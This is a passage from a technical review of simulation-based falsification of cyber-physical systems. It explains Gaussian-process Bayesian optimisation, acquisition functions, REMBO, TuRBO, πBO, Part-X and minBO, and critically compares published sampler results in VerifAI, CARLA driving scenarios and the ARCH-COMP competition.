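1. Draw a few test cases uniformly at random and simulate them, stopping if one is a counterexample. They use two per dimension, so a ten-dimensional problem starts with 20.
2. Fit the model to all the results so far.
3. Use the model to rate untested points by a formula called the acquisition function, and pick the point with the best rating.
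4. Simulate that test case. If its robustness is negative, stop.
5. Otherwise add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Step 3 is a search in its own right, but it needs no simulations because the tool only has to evaluate the model.

### The Gaussian process

The usual model is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown robustness values as random quantities that jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, and it assumes that similar test cases have similar robustness. Khandait (2022), in *Inside the Box*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, gives the formulas for a common version. With one input, the correlation between the robustness at x and at x′ is

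exp(−θ (x − x′)²)

and with several inputs it is the product of one such term per input. The constant θ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The predicted robustness at x and the variance of that prediction are

ŷ(x) = μ + rᵀR⁻¹(f − μ1)

s²(x) = τ² [1 − rᵀR⁻¹r + (1 − 1ᵀR⁻¹r)² / (1ᵀR⁻¹1)]

Here f is the list of n scores so far, **1** in the formulas is a list of n ones, R is the n × n table of correlations between the simulated test cases, and r lists the correlations between x and each of them. The overall level μ and the overall spread τ² come from the data:

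μ = 1ᵀR⁻¹f / (1ᵀR⁻¹1)

τ² = (f − μ1)ᵀR⁻¹(f − μ1) / n

The prediction starts at μ and moves towards the scores of nearby runs. At a test case the tool has already simulated, the prediction equals the score and the uncertainty s is zero. Far from every simulated test case, the prediction approaches μ and the uncertainty is largest.

Suppose there is one input, ranging from 0 to 10, and θ is 0.1. Two simulations gave a robustness of 6 at x = 2 and a robustness of 2 at x = 6. The correlation between them is exp(−1.6), or 0.20, which gives μ = 4 and τ² = 5.0. The point x = 8 has a correlation of 0.03 with the first run and 0.67 with the second, so the model predicts a robustness of 2.4 there, with an uncertainty of 1.8.

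### Three rules and three different choices

A common acquisition function is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a simulation at x would lower the best score so far, f*, if the model is right, counting any result above f* as zero:

EI(x) = (f* − ŷ) Φ((f* − ŷ)/s) + s φ((f* − ŷ)/s)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that value. In the example, f* is 2. The table also gives the model's estimate of the chance that a run at x violates the specification.

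| x | Predicted robustness | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 9.2% |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.52 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.46 | 9.1% |

The next simulation is at x = 8, where expected improvement is highest. The model predicts a lower robustness at 7, but its prediction at 8 is more uncertain, so a much lower score is more likely there.

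Other rules would choose differently from the same model. The lower confidence bound picks the point with the smallest ŷ − βs, where β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Ramezani and colleagues use β = √(0.125 ln(2j + 1)) after j simulations. After two simulations β is 0.45, and the rule picks x = 7. The probability of improvement is the chance that a run scores below some target. The last column of the table gives this probability for a target of zero, and the rule picks the point where it is highest, x = 9. This version suits falsification in principle, since lowering the best score from 2 to 1 does not violate the specification. A fourth rule, Thompson sampling, draws one random curve from the model and picks its lowest point, so its choice varies between draws.

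If the tool simulates x = 8 and gets a robustness of 3, the refitted model has no uncertainty at 8 and predicts higher values around it than before, so the tool will probably choose a point elsewhere next.

### How the model fails

A Gaussian process can't guide the search when every run has the same robustness. If every run so far has scored 1, then f − μ1 is zero, so τ² is zero, and both the uncertainty and the expected improvement are zero everywhere. Khandait notes that the sampler then picks a random point, which makes it uniform random sampling with the extra computation of fitting a model. A variant called crowded expected improvement avoids this by considering all points whose expected improvement is at least a fixed share of the best and picking the one farthest from earlier test cases. When expected improvement is zero everywhere, every point qualifies, so the variant spreads its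 tests out.

Jumps in the score cause a different problem. A slightly larger throttle can trigger a gear change within the time window that the specification covers, which can change the robustness abruptly. The model uses the same θ for the jump and the smooth stretches on either side. Two close test cases with very different scores push θ up, so correlations fade quickly with distance and each simulation gives little information beyond its immediate surroundings.

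The fitting time grows with the cube of the number of simulations, because the tool has to invert R. A fit to 1,500 results takes about 3,400 times as long as a fit to 100. With a fast simulator, the fitting can easily take longer than the simulations it saves.

Bayesian optimisation has the most trouble when there are many inputs. In a space with 40 inputs, almost every point is far from all the simulated ones, and the uncertainty is largest at the edges, where the model has data on one side only. The acquisition function therefore keeps choosing test cases with inputs at their limits. Ramezani and colleagues found that plain Bayesian optimisation violated one 40-input transmission specification in all 20 searches, after 13 simulations on average, because the violations happened to be at the extremes. On three other 40-input transmission specifications, whose violations were not near the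 edges, it found none in 60 searches of 1,000 simulations each.

Even with two inputs, low robustness can lead a search away from the violations. Khandait tested a small system with two modes, whose runs start anywhere in a 2-by-2 square. Runs that start in the lower part of the square have low robustness because they pass close to the unsafe region, but they never enter it. The violations come from runs that start in a smaller square, covering 0.25% of the starting area, where the system switches into its other mode. In 50 searches per method, each limited to 300 simulations, Bayesian optimisation combined with local searches found violations 11 times and uniform random sampling 17 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

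A third method, PySOAR-C, succeeded 39 times. It uses robustness to choose where to start each local search, but the local search itself looks for modes that the system has not yet visited. This requires knowing what the modes are and what triggers them, so the method doesn't work on a true black box.

### Searching a random slice of the space

REMBO handles problems with many input dimensions by searching in fewer, on the assumption that only a few combinations of the inputs matter. It draws a random matrix A, uses Bayesian optimisation to choose a short vector z, and simulates the test case x = Az. The Gaussian process then models a function of, for example, two or four variables instead of ten.

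Suppose each input is rescaled to run from −1 (minimum) to 1 (maximum), and z is (1.2, −0.4). If the row of A for the first throttle value is (0.3, −0.9), that value is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, or 86% throttle. If the row for the second is (1.1, 0.5), the value is 1.32 − 0.20 = 1.12. This is above the maximum, so the tool sets it to 1, or full throttle.

Ramezani and colleagues report that an earlier falsification study found Bayesian optimisation with REMBO comparable to other optimisers such as CMA-ES. They object that the clipping sends many test cases to the boundary of the space, so the search explores the boundary too heavily. They also point out that nobody knows how to choose the number of dimensions for z in advance. The earlier study used a different projection for each example, without clear advice on which was best.

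The search may be unable to find a violation if z has too few dimensions. For the speed limit of 120, a violation is most likely when at least six inputs are at the correct extreme. With two dimensions, each input is a sum of random multiples of the two numbers in z, so it is positive on one side of a line through the origin of the plane of z and negative on the other. Six such lines cut the plane into 12 wedges, so the search can reach only 12 of the 64 corners. If the entries of A are as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that the correct corner is among them is 12/64, or 19%. With four dimensions, the search can reach 52 corners, and the chance rises to 81%. When the correct corner is missing, no simulation with the same A can reach it, so the tool has to draw a new matrix. Two later methods, HeSBO and ALEBO, build their projections differently, but Ramezani and colleagues write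 that both still depend heavily on choosing the right size.

### Trust regions and prior guesses

Ramezani and colleagues tested two alternatives that keep all the inputs. One of them, TuRBO, fits its model only inside a box around the best test case so far, called a trust region, and chooses the next test case from that box. If the new run scores lower than the best, the box moves to the new test case, and after repeated successes it doubles in size. If the search stops improving, the box halves. Once the box is smaller than a set minimum, TuRBO discards it and starts a new one. A small box has less unexplored space at its edges and is less likely to contain a jump.

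The other method, πBO, lets an engineer state beforehand where violations are likely. It multiplies the acquisition function by π(x) raised to the power b/j, where π(x) is the probability the engineer assigned to x, b expresses confidence in the guess, and j is the number of the current round. The exponent shrinks as the search goes on, so a wrong guess gradually loses influence. The researchers used a U-shaped guess that gives each outer quarter of an input's range a probability of 0.4 and each inner quarter 0.1.

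They compared these with plain Bayesian optimisation and two methods that use no model. One was the line-search method from Ramezani's earlier paper, which optimises along random lines through the parameter space. The other was a passive sampler that alternates between corner points and uniformly random points, starting with a corner. Every method ran 20 searches of up to 1,000 simulations on each specification. The table averages the success rates separately over 13 specifications for which the alternating sampler found a violation in every search and 11 for which it mostly failed to find one.

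| Method | 13 easy specifications | 11 hard specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating corners and random points | 100% | 9% |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 97% | 16% |
| πBO with the U-shaped guess | 93% | 40% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% |
| TuRBO with the lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% |

The researchers sorted the specifications into the two groups by the alternating sampler's results, so its row partly reflects that sorting, and the comparison among the other samplers is more informative. TuRBO gained most on hard specifications and did worse on easy ones. One easy specification, for a neural-network controller with 12 inputs, could be violated only with some inputs at their limits. TuRBO found a violation in only two of 20 searches, because it searches the inside of its box and hardly ever tests the limits. The alternating sampler found one in all 20, after 83 simulations on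 average.

TuRBO also did poorly on an artificial two-input problem that has its violations at one corner and is designed so that the score falls in the wrong direction. In the hardest version, plain Bayesian optimisation, πBO, line search and the alternating sampler succeeded in every search, while TuRBO with the lower confidence bound succeeded in 11 of 20.

TuRBO did much better than other samplers on some specifications in the hard group. On one transmission specification with ten inputs, it succeeded in every search, after 161 simulations on average, while line search succeeded in 6 out of 20 and plain Bayesian optimisation in none. On one five-car specification with 40 inputs, TuRBO succeeded in 95% of searches and line search in 10%. A model of an F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system had only three inputs, but the alternating sampler found a violation in one search, compared with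 14 for TuRBO.

TuRBO also did poorly when robustness was flat. One specification forbids a particular sequence of gears at particular times, and every safe run gets the same score, so the model has no slope to follow. The four versions of TuRBO succeeded in 5 to 9 searches out of 20. They did not reliably beat the alternating sampler, which succeeded in 6 without learning from earlier runs.

Plain Bayesian optimisation did best on problems with few inputs and an informative score. For the delta-sigma modulator with the narrowest input range, ±0.35, it found a violation in all 20 searches, after 108 simulations on average. With the same limit of 1,000 simulations, the Monte Carlo method of Abbas and colleagues succeeded in 21 of 100 searches. The two studies may have built the input signal differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

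πBO's wrong guesses faded more slowly than its formula suggests at first sight. Suppose that b is 10 and the weights of the separate inputs multiply. For one input, the U-shaped guess favours the outer quarters by a factor of 4 in round 10, and by only 1.15 in round 100. With 40 inputs, a test case with every input in an outer quarter still has an advantage of 1.15⁴⁰, or about 250, in round 100. This may be part of the reason why πBO managed one success in 60 searches on the three transmission specifications that had 40 inputs and no violations near the edges.

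The study also compared acquisition rules inside TuRBO. Averaged over the hard specifications, the lower confidence bound succeeded in 80% of searches, Thompson sampling in 76%, and the probability of improvement in 75% with a target of −1 and 70% with a target of 0. Ramezani and colleagues recommend the lower confidence bound, but most of its lead comes from the 40-input version of the five-car specification. There it succeeded 19 times, compared with 9 for Thompson sampling and, for the probability of improvement, 12 with a target of −1 and 0 with a target of 0. Without that specification, all four rules average between 76% and 79%. The researchers attribute the gap between the two targets to the lowest possible robustness on that specification, which is just below −1, but an engineer would not know that value before the search.

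The study did not test pure uniform random sampling. The alternating sampler chooses about half its points uniformly at random, so its results give a rough idea of how pure random sampling would have performed, but an exact comparison would need a separate set of searches.

### Part-X

Part-X, from Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, tries to estimate how much of the parameter space violates the specification and where those parts are. It splits the space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. Khandait sets out the steps:

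1. Start with the whole space, and cut it into boxes.
2. In each undecided box, simulate a few evenly spread test cases, then several more that expected improvement picks.
3. Evaluate the box's model at many random points, and find the lowest value of ŷ − 1.96s and the highest value of ŷ + 1.96s. These are the lowest and highest robustness that seem plausible in the box at 95% confidence.
4. If the lowest plausible value is above zero, label the box as satisfying the specification. If the highest is below zero, label it as violating. Otherwise leave it undecided.
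5. Spend some more simulations on the labelled boxes, mostly where the models predict negative robustness, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.
6. Cut the undecided boxes again and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or the boxes are too small to cut.

For example, if the predictions in a box lie between 3 and 5 and the uncertainty is never above 1, the lowest plausible robustness is at least 3 − 1.96, or about 1. Part-X therefore labels the box as satisfying the specification and spends most of its remaining simulations elsewhere. A box that contains a boundary between safe and violating test cases stays undecided, so the small boxes are concentrated along that boundary.

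At the end, the tool estimates the violating fraction. It can add up the violating and undecided boxes, which usually overestimates the fraction, or use the models to estimate how much of the space has negative robustness. Khandait tested both estimates on three standard mathematical functions with two inputs, treating values below zero as violations. Part-X ran 50 times with 5,000 evaluations per search. The reference figure came from 250,000 uniform random draws.

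| Function | Violating fraction, random draws | Part-X, from its models | Part-X, violating and undecided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 40.7% | 40.7% | 72% |
| Goldstein–Price | 7.6% | 7.6% | 35% |
| Himmelblau | 17.0% | 17.6% | 34% |

These figures are for the smallest of three grids of random points that Khandait tried in step 3. With the larger grids, the percentage in the last column fell to 16–18% for Goldstein–Price and barely changed for the other two.

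Part-X's models missed by less than 0.1 percentage points on Rosenbrock and Goldstein–Price, where uniform random sampling with the same 5,000 evaluations would typically miss by about 0.7 and 0.4 points. On Himmelblau's function, their estimate was 0.6 points too high, about the typical error of 5,000 random draws. The 50 searches agreed almost perfectly, so running Part-X again would not have revealed this error. The upper estimates at 95% and 99% were slightly higher still, so they are valid upper bounds but do not show how far off the central estimate was.

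These functions are also much easier than most falsification problems. Each has only two inputs, and uniform random sampling would find a violation in any of them within about 13 evaluations on average. Accurate estimates of a violating fraction of 8% do not show that Part-X can measure one of 0.01% in ten dimensions.

Pedrielli and colleagues state one assumption about the robustness function, that it is locally continuous. The function may jump, but the space must divide into pieces on which it is continuous. This assumption is weaker than the one a single Gaussian process needs, and it fits systems that switch between modes. They write that in the long run the error shrinks to a minimum that depends on the smallest box size the user allows.

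With a limited number of simulations, the bounds depend on the Gaussian process in each box correctly describing the robustness between the simulated points. This is a stronger assumption than local continuity, because a continuous function can still dip below zero in a region so narrow that every test case in the box misses it. The model would then predict safe values with little uncertainty, and Part-X would label the box as satisfying. The 3/n bound for uniform random sampling needs no such assumption. Part-X can give a much tighter estimate than 3/n when its models fit, but an engineer who wants to use that estimate in a safety argument would have to show that they fit.

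### Several specifications at once

When engineers join several specifications with "and", the joint score at each point reflects only one of them, and the scale problem can hide the others. Fitting a separate Gaussian process to each specification, instead of one to the joint score, avoids this loss of information and requires no extra simulations.

*An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) shows the effect on a made-up problem with one input. One formula scores lowest near x = 0 but can't be violated there. The other holds almost everywhere but fails in narrow dips near 0.7 and 0.85. With a single model, the search used many evaluations near zero before ruling it out, and needed about 55 on average to find a violation. With one model per formula, it needed about 17.

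Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos turn this into a method called minBO in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*. In each round, minBO fits one Gaussian process per specification and finds the point with the highest expected improvement under each model. For every model, improvement means scoring below the lowest score so far on any specification. It then simulates whichever of these points has the highest expected improvement. The fitting time grows in proportion to the number of specifications.

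An experiment in S-TaLiRo compared minBO with plain Bayesian optimisation in 50 searches of up to 300 simulations per system. Both methods started from the same initial test cases.

| System | minBO: successes | minBO: mean simulations | Plain: successes | Plain: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground avoidance | 50 | 16.3 | 38 | 24.5 |
| Automatic transmission | 48 | 68.7 | 49 | 65.8 |

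The F-16 had to stay above the ground, its autopilot had to switch off eventually, and the aircraft had to be in a stable position at that point. The scores of these specifications differ greatly in size, and the stability score masked the altitude score. The three transmission specifications all limited the car's speed in similar ways, so none masked another, and the two methods did equally well. Without a uniform random search on the F-16, it is hard to tell how difficult that problem was.

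minBO doesn't remove the influence of units completely, because it still compares expected improvements between specifications. Suppose that the lowest score so far is 5, from a speed limit. The speed model offers a point with a predicted margin of 5.5 and an uncertainty of 2, for an expected improvement of about 0.6. The engine model offers a point with a predicted margin of 1,000 rpm and an uncertainty of 500, for an expected improvement of about 4. The tool simulates the engine's point. If the engineer had recorded engine speed in revolutions per hour, its expected improvement would be about 255, and the engine would win many more rounds. The bandit method of Zhang and colleagues avoids this by comparing relative gains.

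Khandait developed a related method, LS-emiBO, to find violations with less computation than minBO. It weights the expected improvement of each specification, favouring those likely to have the lowest score. ConBO-LS, which Ψ-TaLiRo has used in the yearly competition, also searches for violations of several specifications at once, though it is unconfirmed whether it uses the same weighting. If a specification does not split into parts joined by "and", these methods have only one score to model and lose their advantage over ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

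## What happened when samplers were compared inside one toolkit?

VerifAI includes Halton, cross-entropy, bandit and Bayesian optimisation samplers, so researchers can switch samplers while keeping the simulator, monitor and parameter space the same. This removes many of the differences that make results from separate papers hard to compare. Most studies comparing samplers in VerifAI count all the counterexamples a sampler finds, whereas the yearly competition counts how many simulations a sampler needs to find its first.

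### Seven driving scenarios, thirty minutes each

Viswanadha and colleagues tested their new bandit sampler in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on seven situations from a US government list of common pre-crash scenarios. Each search ran for 30 minutes, and each simulation covered at most about 30 seconds of driving. The centre of the car under test had to stay at least 5 metres from the centres of other vehicles.

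Cross-entropy found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler slightly fewer, and Halton sampling fewer still. The researchers concluded from scatter plots of the sampled points that only the bandit sampler balanced number and variety. Its points were more varied than cross-entropy's.

The evidence for this ranking is limited. The paper presents the counts as bar charts and the variety as plots, without a numerical measure of variety, and it mentions no repeated searches. A simulation can take a minute or more, so a search running five at once probably completed 100 to 150 simulations. If a third of 120 simulations fail, the number of failures typically varies by about five in either direction by chance alone. A small gap between cross-entropy and the bandit sampler could easily reverse in a second search.

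Viswanadha and colleagues describe violations of the distance rule as roughly collisions and near-collisions, but in the three scenarios that involve overtaking, many of the counterexamples may be ordinary overtaking. Lanes are typically about 3.5 metres wide, so two cars passing safely side by side would be less than 5 metres apart and would violate the rule.

The same experiment measured the benefit of running five simulations in parallel. The table gives the increase in the number of simulations completed in 30 minutes, averaged over Halton and cross-entropy sampling. The last column compares the widths of the 95% confidence intervals that the parallel Halton search and the serial search produced for the probability that a random scene is unsafe.

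| Scenario | Speedup | Interval width, parallel ÷ serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Oncoming car turns left across the path | 3.96 | 0.51 |
| 2. Car under test turns left across traffic | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| 3. Car under test overtakes and returns to its lane | 3.87 | 0.48 |
| 4. Another car overtakes it | 4.27 | 0.53 |
| 5. It overtakes but cannot return to its lane | 2.73 | 0.61 |
| 6. Pedestrian crosses unexpectedly | 3.26 | 0.56 |
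| 7. Pedestrian crosses in front of two cars | 5.04 | 0.44 |

Five processes should not do more than five times the work, so the speedup of 5.04 probably reflects differences in simulation length, since some runs stop early when a condition in the Scenic program is met. The intervals narrow roughly as expected. Their width shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many simulations halve it.

The intervals assume random draws, so Viswanadha and colleagues calculated them only for Halton sampling, which they treat as an approximation. Active samplers have less information to work with when simulations run in parallel, because with five workers a sampler has to choose each new test case while up to four other simulations are still running.

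### Five distance rules at once

Viswanadha and colleagues also tested a scenario in which several other cars approach an intersection and go straight or turn. They set five rules, each requiring the car under test to stay at least 5 metres from one particular vehicle, and looked for a run that broke as many as possible.

| Sampler and priorities | Rules broken, serial | Rules broken, parallel |
|---|---|---|
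| Bandit, rules ranked from first to last | 4 | 5 |
| Bandit, partial ranking | 4 | 5 |
| Bandit, no ranking | 3 | 4 |

They then merged the five rules into one specification that a run violated only by breaking all five. Cross-entropy found no counterexample to it.

This comparison changed both the sampler and the specification. The bandit sampler could build on runs that broke only some of the rules, whereas the merged specification gave no credit for breaking four of the five. If each rule failed independently in 20% of random runs, all five would fail together in about one run in 3,100, and 150 random simulations would have only a 5% chance of producing such a run. The bandit sampler might well have failed on the merged specification too, because it learns only from counterexamples. The experiment supports giving partial credit, but it doesn't show that the bandit sampler is better than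 cross-entropy.

The benefit of ranking the rules is also uncertain, because it is one extra broken rule in each column and the paper does not report whether a second search would give the same numbers.

### Bayesian optimisation against cross-entropy

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) used VerifAI and CARLA to test adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Four cars drove in a line, and the sampler controlled the first. A run counted as a success for the search if cars further back collided with each other but not with the lead car.

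The comparison covered two samplers, with 100 simulations for each combination of sampler, input format and driving conditions. In the simpler formats, the lead car's input followed a fixed pattern with three or six adjustable numbers. In the free-form format, the sampler set a throttle or brake value every six seconds, and the tool interpolated between them.

| Input format | Bayesian optimisation | Cross-entropy |
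|---|---|---|
| Pattern with three parameters | 246 | 185 |
| Pattern with six parameters | 178 | 169 |
| Free-form, starting from rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| Free-form, starting at a steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

The free-form counts are larger partly because they cover more conditions. If the researchers tested every whole-metre distance in their stated ranges, each sampler had 800 simulations per pattern and 3,900 per free-form row. On that assumption, Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 41% of free-form simulations from rest and cross-entropy in 9%.

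The two samplers had similar totals for the six-parameter pattern, 169 and 178 successes, but their successes were spread very differently across distances. For distances of 2 to 5 metres, the paper lists how many runs ended with the lead car being hit or with no crash at all. If all the other runs were successes, cross-entropy had 94 successes at 2 to 4 metres and Bayesian optimisation had 9, while at 6 to 9 metres cross-entropy had about 7 and Bayesian optimisation about 80.

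Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues think that Bayesian optimisation converges faster, while cross-entropy explores more evenly and needs more than 100 simulations. This is plausible because, for example, a cross-entropy sampler with eight inputs and five buckets for each would have to learn 40 probabilities from 100 results. They also write that Bayesian optimisation generally does better with fewer variables, but its lead was largest in the free-form version, which had the most variables.

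Another possible explanation is that the successful inputs lay at the limits of their ranges. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues observe that Bayesian optimisation tended towards extreme values, and Ramezani and colleagues found that it does this in large parameter spaces even when the violations are elsewhere. A passive sampler that favoured extreme inputs might have done just as well here.

The study had no such baseline, nor any uniform random search, so its results show that Bayesian optimisation produced more successes than cross-entropy, but not whether either needed fewer simulations than random sampling. For free-form runs from rest, cross-entropy learned nothing useful if about 9% of random runs succeed, but did well if only 1% do. The study also reports no repeated searches under the same conditions, though the free-form gap is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

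### A revised bandit sampler against Halton sampling

Chang, Xu and colleagues make a more informative comparison in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*. They criticise the 2021 bandit sampler for discarding what it has learned whenever it finds a more important failure. Their version keeps the earlier results and gives each broken rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. For four rules ranked from first to last, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A bucket's reward is the average total weight of the rules broken in its runs, as a share of the maximum.

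They divided each scenario into parts with different rules and gave each part its own sampler. Each sampler ran 900 simulations per part in the driving scenarios and 600 in the robot scenario, spread over three random seeds. The table shows the percentage of simulations that broke at least one rule.

| Scenario and part | Revised bandit | 2021 bandit | Halton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an obstruction, part 1 | 31.3 | 16.9 | 10.0 |
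| Avoiding an obstruction, part 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Avoiding an obstruction, part 3 | 57.1 | 75.3 | 29.9 |
| Changing lanes, part 1 | 73.9 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
| Changing lanes, part 2 | 51.4 | 44.8 | 33.3 |
| Crossing an intersection, part 1 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Crossing an intersection, part 2 | 98.0 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| Crossing an intersection, part 3 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 57.0 |
| Robot fetching a box | 86.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
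| Robot delivering the box | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 2021 bandit beat Halton sampling on six parts, tied on three and lost on one. Its lead was large in the obstruction scenario and small at the intersection. The revised bandit beat Halton sampling on seven parts and lost on one.

Halton sampling found violations in at least 10% of simulations in every test, so it would typically find a first counterexample within about ten simulations. An active sampler could save at most a handful of those. Feedback could help more in finding rare, severe failures. In the first part of the intersection scenario, 7.7% of the revised bandit's simulations reached the most severe combination of violations that any sampler found, compared with 1.0% for each of the other two samplers.

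On the intersection scenario, the revised bandit took 8.84 seconds per sample, the 2021 bandit 11.17 and Halton sampling 14.15. Calculating a Halton point takes almost no time, so the difference probably comes from how long the scenes take to generate or simulate. In 30 minutes, the three samplers would complete about 204, 161 and 127 samples. A comparison with a fixed time limit, like the 2021 one, can therefore give one sampler many more attempts than another.

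### First, many or varied

The best sampler depends on whether an engineer wants one counterexample, many, or many different kinds. Suppose one kind of failure fills 5% of the parameter space and a second, unrelated kind fills 0.5%. Three samplers each have 300 simulations. They run the same uniform random test cases for the first 30 and find the common failure. One sampler continues to sample uniformly. The other two use 50% and 90% of their remaining simulations in a small region around the known failure, where half of all test cases fail.

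| Later simulations near the known failure | Expected counterexamples | Chance of finding the rarer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 78% |
| Half | 77 | 56% |
| 90% | 125 | 25% |

All three samplers find their first counterexample at the same time, so they tie on that measure. The third does best on the number of counterexamples, and the first does best at finding both kinds of failure.

Feedback can speed up the search for a first counterexample only if the sampler learns from safe runs, as Bayesian optimisation does. After the first failure, finding more can take few simulations. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes an algorithm that builds explanations of why runs fail and uses them to find further failures. On an F-16 model, it needed 400 simulations to find one counterexample and 500 in total to find fifty. The average of ten simulations per counterexample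 therefore greatly understates the number needed to find the first.

A sampler can also find many successful inputs that are mostly alike. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues grouped the successful free-form inputs by similarity and found only two or three clusters for each set of conditions they analysed. Bayesian optimisation's 1,594 successes therefore represent far fewer than 1,594 kinds of failure, and cross-entropy's 369 may represent nearly as many kinds as those 1,594 do.

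Some researchers now report the variety of counterexamples separately. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) defines falsification diversity, the average diversity of the counterexamples found in repeated searches, alongside the falsification rate. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, count the distinct combinations of rules that an automated driver breaks. They used a bandit sampler from VerifAI to run 30 simulations in each of 100 common traffic scenarios without pedestrians. A simple rule-based driver broke at least one rule in 76.6% of the 3,000 simulations, which gave about 2,300 counterexamples but only 168 combinations, or about 14 per combination. They did not try another sampler, so their results do not show whether the bandit sampler found more combinations than a passive one would.

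Measures of how varied the counterexamples are can disagree. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that trains a controller to steer and accelerate a car so that others crash. Each method ran four times with 1,000 samples. Lower discrepancy and dispersion mean that the counterexamples cover the possible kinds of crash more evenly.

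| Scenario and method | Counterexamples | Seconds per simulation | Discrepancy | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, cross-entropy | 528 ± 41 | 3.6 | 0.111 | 0.954 |
| Single lane, reinforcement learning | 104 ± 49 | 7.3 | 0.094 | 0.903 |
| Several lanes, cross-entropy | 118 ± 6 | 2.2 | 0.092 | 0.852 |
| Several lanes, reinforcement learning | 155 ± 8 | 7.2 | 0.147 | 0.830 |

On the single-lane road, cross-entropy found five times as many counterexamples as reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning covered the kinds of crash slightly better by both measures. On the road with several lanes, reinforcement learning found more counterexamples per simulation, and the two measures of coverage favoured different methods. Cross-entropy found more per minute of simulation on that road, about 3.2 counterexamples compared with about 1.3 for reinforcement learning.

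An active sampler's count can also vary widely between runs. On the single-lane road, the standard deviation of cross-entropy's count was 41, compared with about 16 for independent draws with the same success rate. A lucky or unlucky start probably affects the rest of the search, so the usual formula for random error can make a single active search look more reliable than it is. With several lanes, though, cross-entropy's spread was no larger than independent draws would give, and four runs are too few to estimate the spread well.

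A better algorithm can make samples more varied without making failures fewer or milder. In the study with the obstruction and lane-change scenarios, the revised bandit's lane-change samples were more varied than the 2021 bandit's and, on average, broke more important rules. However, raising the revised bandit's exploration setting spread its samples more evenly and lowered the average severity of the violations.

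### Counterexamples as training data

Variety matters most when engineers use the counterexamples to retrain a neural network. In a 2018 study of a network that detects cars in road images, Dreossi and colleagues added 750 counterexamples from each sampler to a training set of 1,500 images. They then tested the retrained networks on counterexamples from every sampler. Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the cars that it detects. The gains in both are in percentage points, averaged over five test sets, and each result is an average of five experiments.

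| Source of the added images | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Uniform random with a minimum distance between counterexamples | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Halton sampling | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Ordinary edits such as cropping and blurring | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Cross-entropy sampling found the images on which the original network did worst. The network's precision was 37% on those images, compared with 62% on the counterexamples from uniform random sampling. Training on the cross-entropy images raised precision as much as training on the Halton images did, but it improved recall much less. Dreossi and colleagues attribute Halton sampling's good results to the greater diversity of its images.

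They also combined the two approaches. They first collected counterexamples by uniform random sampling, identified their most common features, and then limited the search to images with those features. This produced 329 misclassified images in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling. Training on 250 of these images improved the network about as much as training on 750 from the other samplers. A concentrated search can therefore provide useful training data if a broad search comes first.

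Fremont and colleagues got a similar result with the Boeing taxiing system. They generated new training images from a general Scenic program, once with random sampling and once with Halton sampling. The aircraft met its specification in 82% of about 4,000 test runs with the network trained on random samples and in 83% with the one trained on Halton samples, up from 55% originally. It left the runway in 3.9% of runs with the random-sample network and 0.6% with the Halton network. The one-point difference in meeting the specification could be due to chance. The difference in runway departures is too large to be explained by chance in the test runs, but chance in training the networks could account for part of it.

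Both networks still performed badly about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crossed it. To see whether VerifAI could find this weakness by itself, the researchers ran the cross-entropy sampler on the first retrained network for about 1,200 simulations. The sampler started with a 10% chance of choosing each 200-metre stretch of the runway. By the end, it had a 79% chance of choosing the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 metres, 16% for 1,200 to 1,400 metres and 5% for the first 200 metres. The network performed worst in these three stretches.

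An engineer could use that distribution to diagnose the fault, but it was less useful for retraining. Fremont and colleagues enlarged the training set by 20% and trained the network further. The aircraft then met its specification in 85% of runs when the added images came from the general program, 82% when they came from the distribution that cross-entropy had learned, and 73% when they came only from around the crossing. The 82% rate was no better than the rate before retraining. The best result, 86%, came from training a network from scratch with a hand-written program that put more weight on the crossing but still covered the whole runway.

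## Does active search beat uniform random sampling on shared benchmarks?

In ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition, active tools usually do better than uniform random sampling, and they find violations of some specifications for which random sampling finds none. But on nearly half of the specifications, random sampling finds violations so quickly that there is little room for improvement, and on a few it beats well-developed active tools. The competition scores random sampling alongside the tools, a baseline that most of the VerifAI studies lacked.

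### How the competition works

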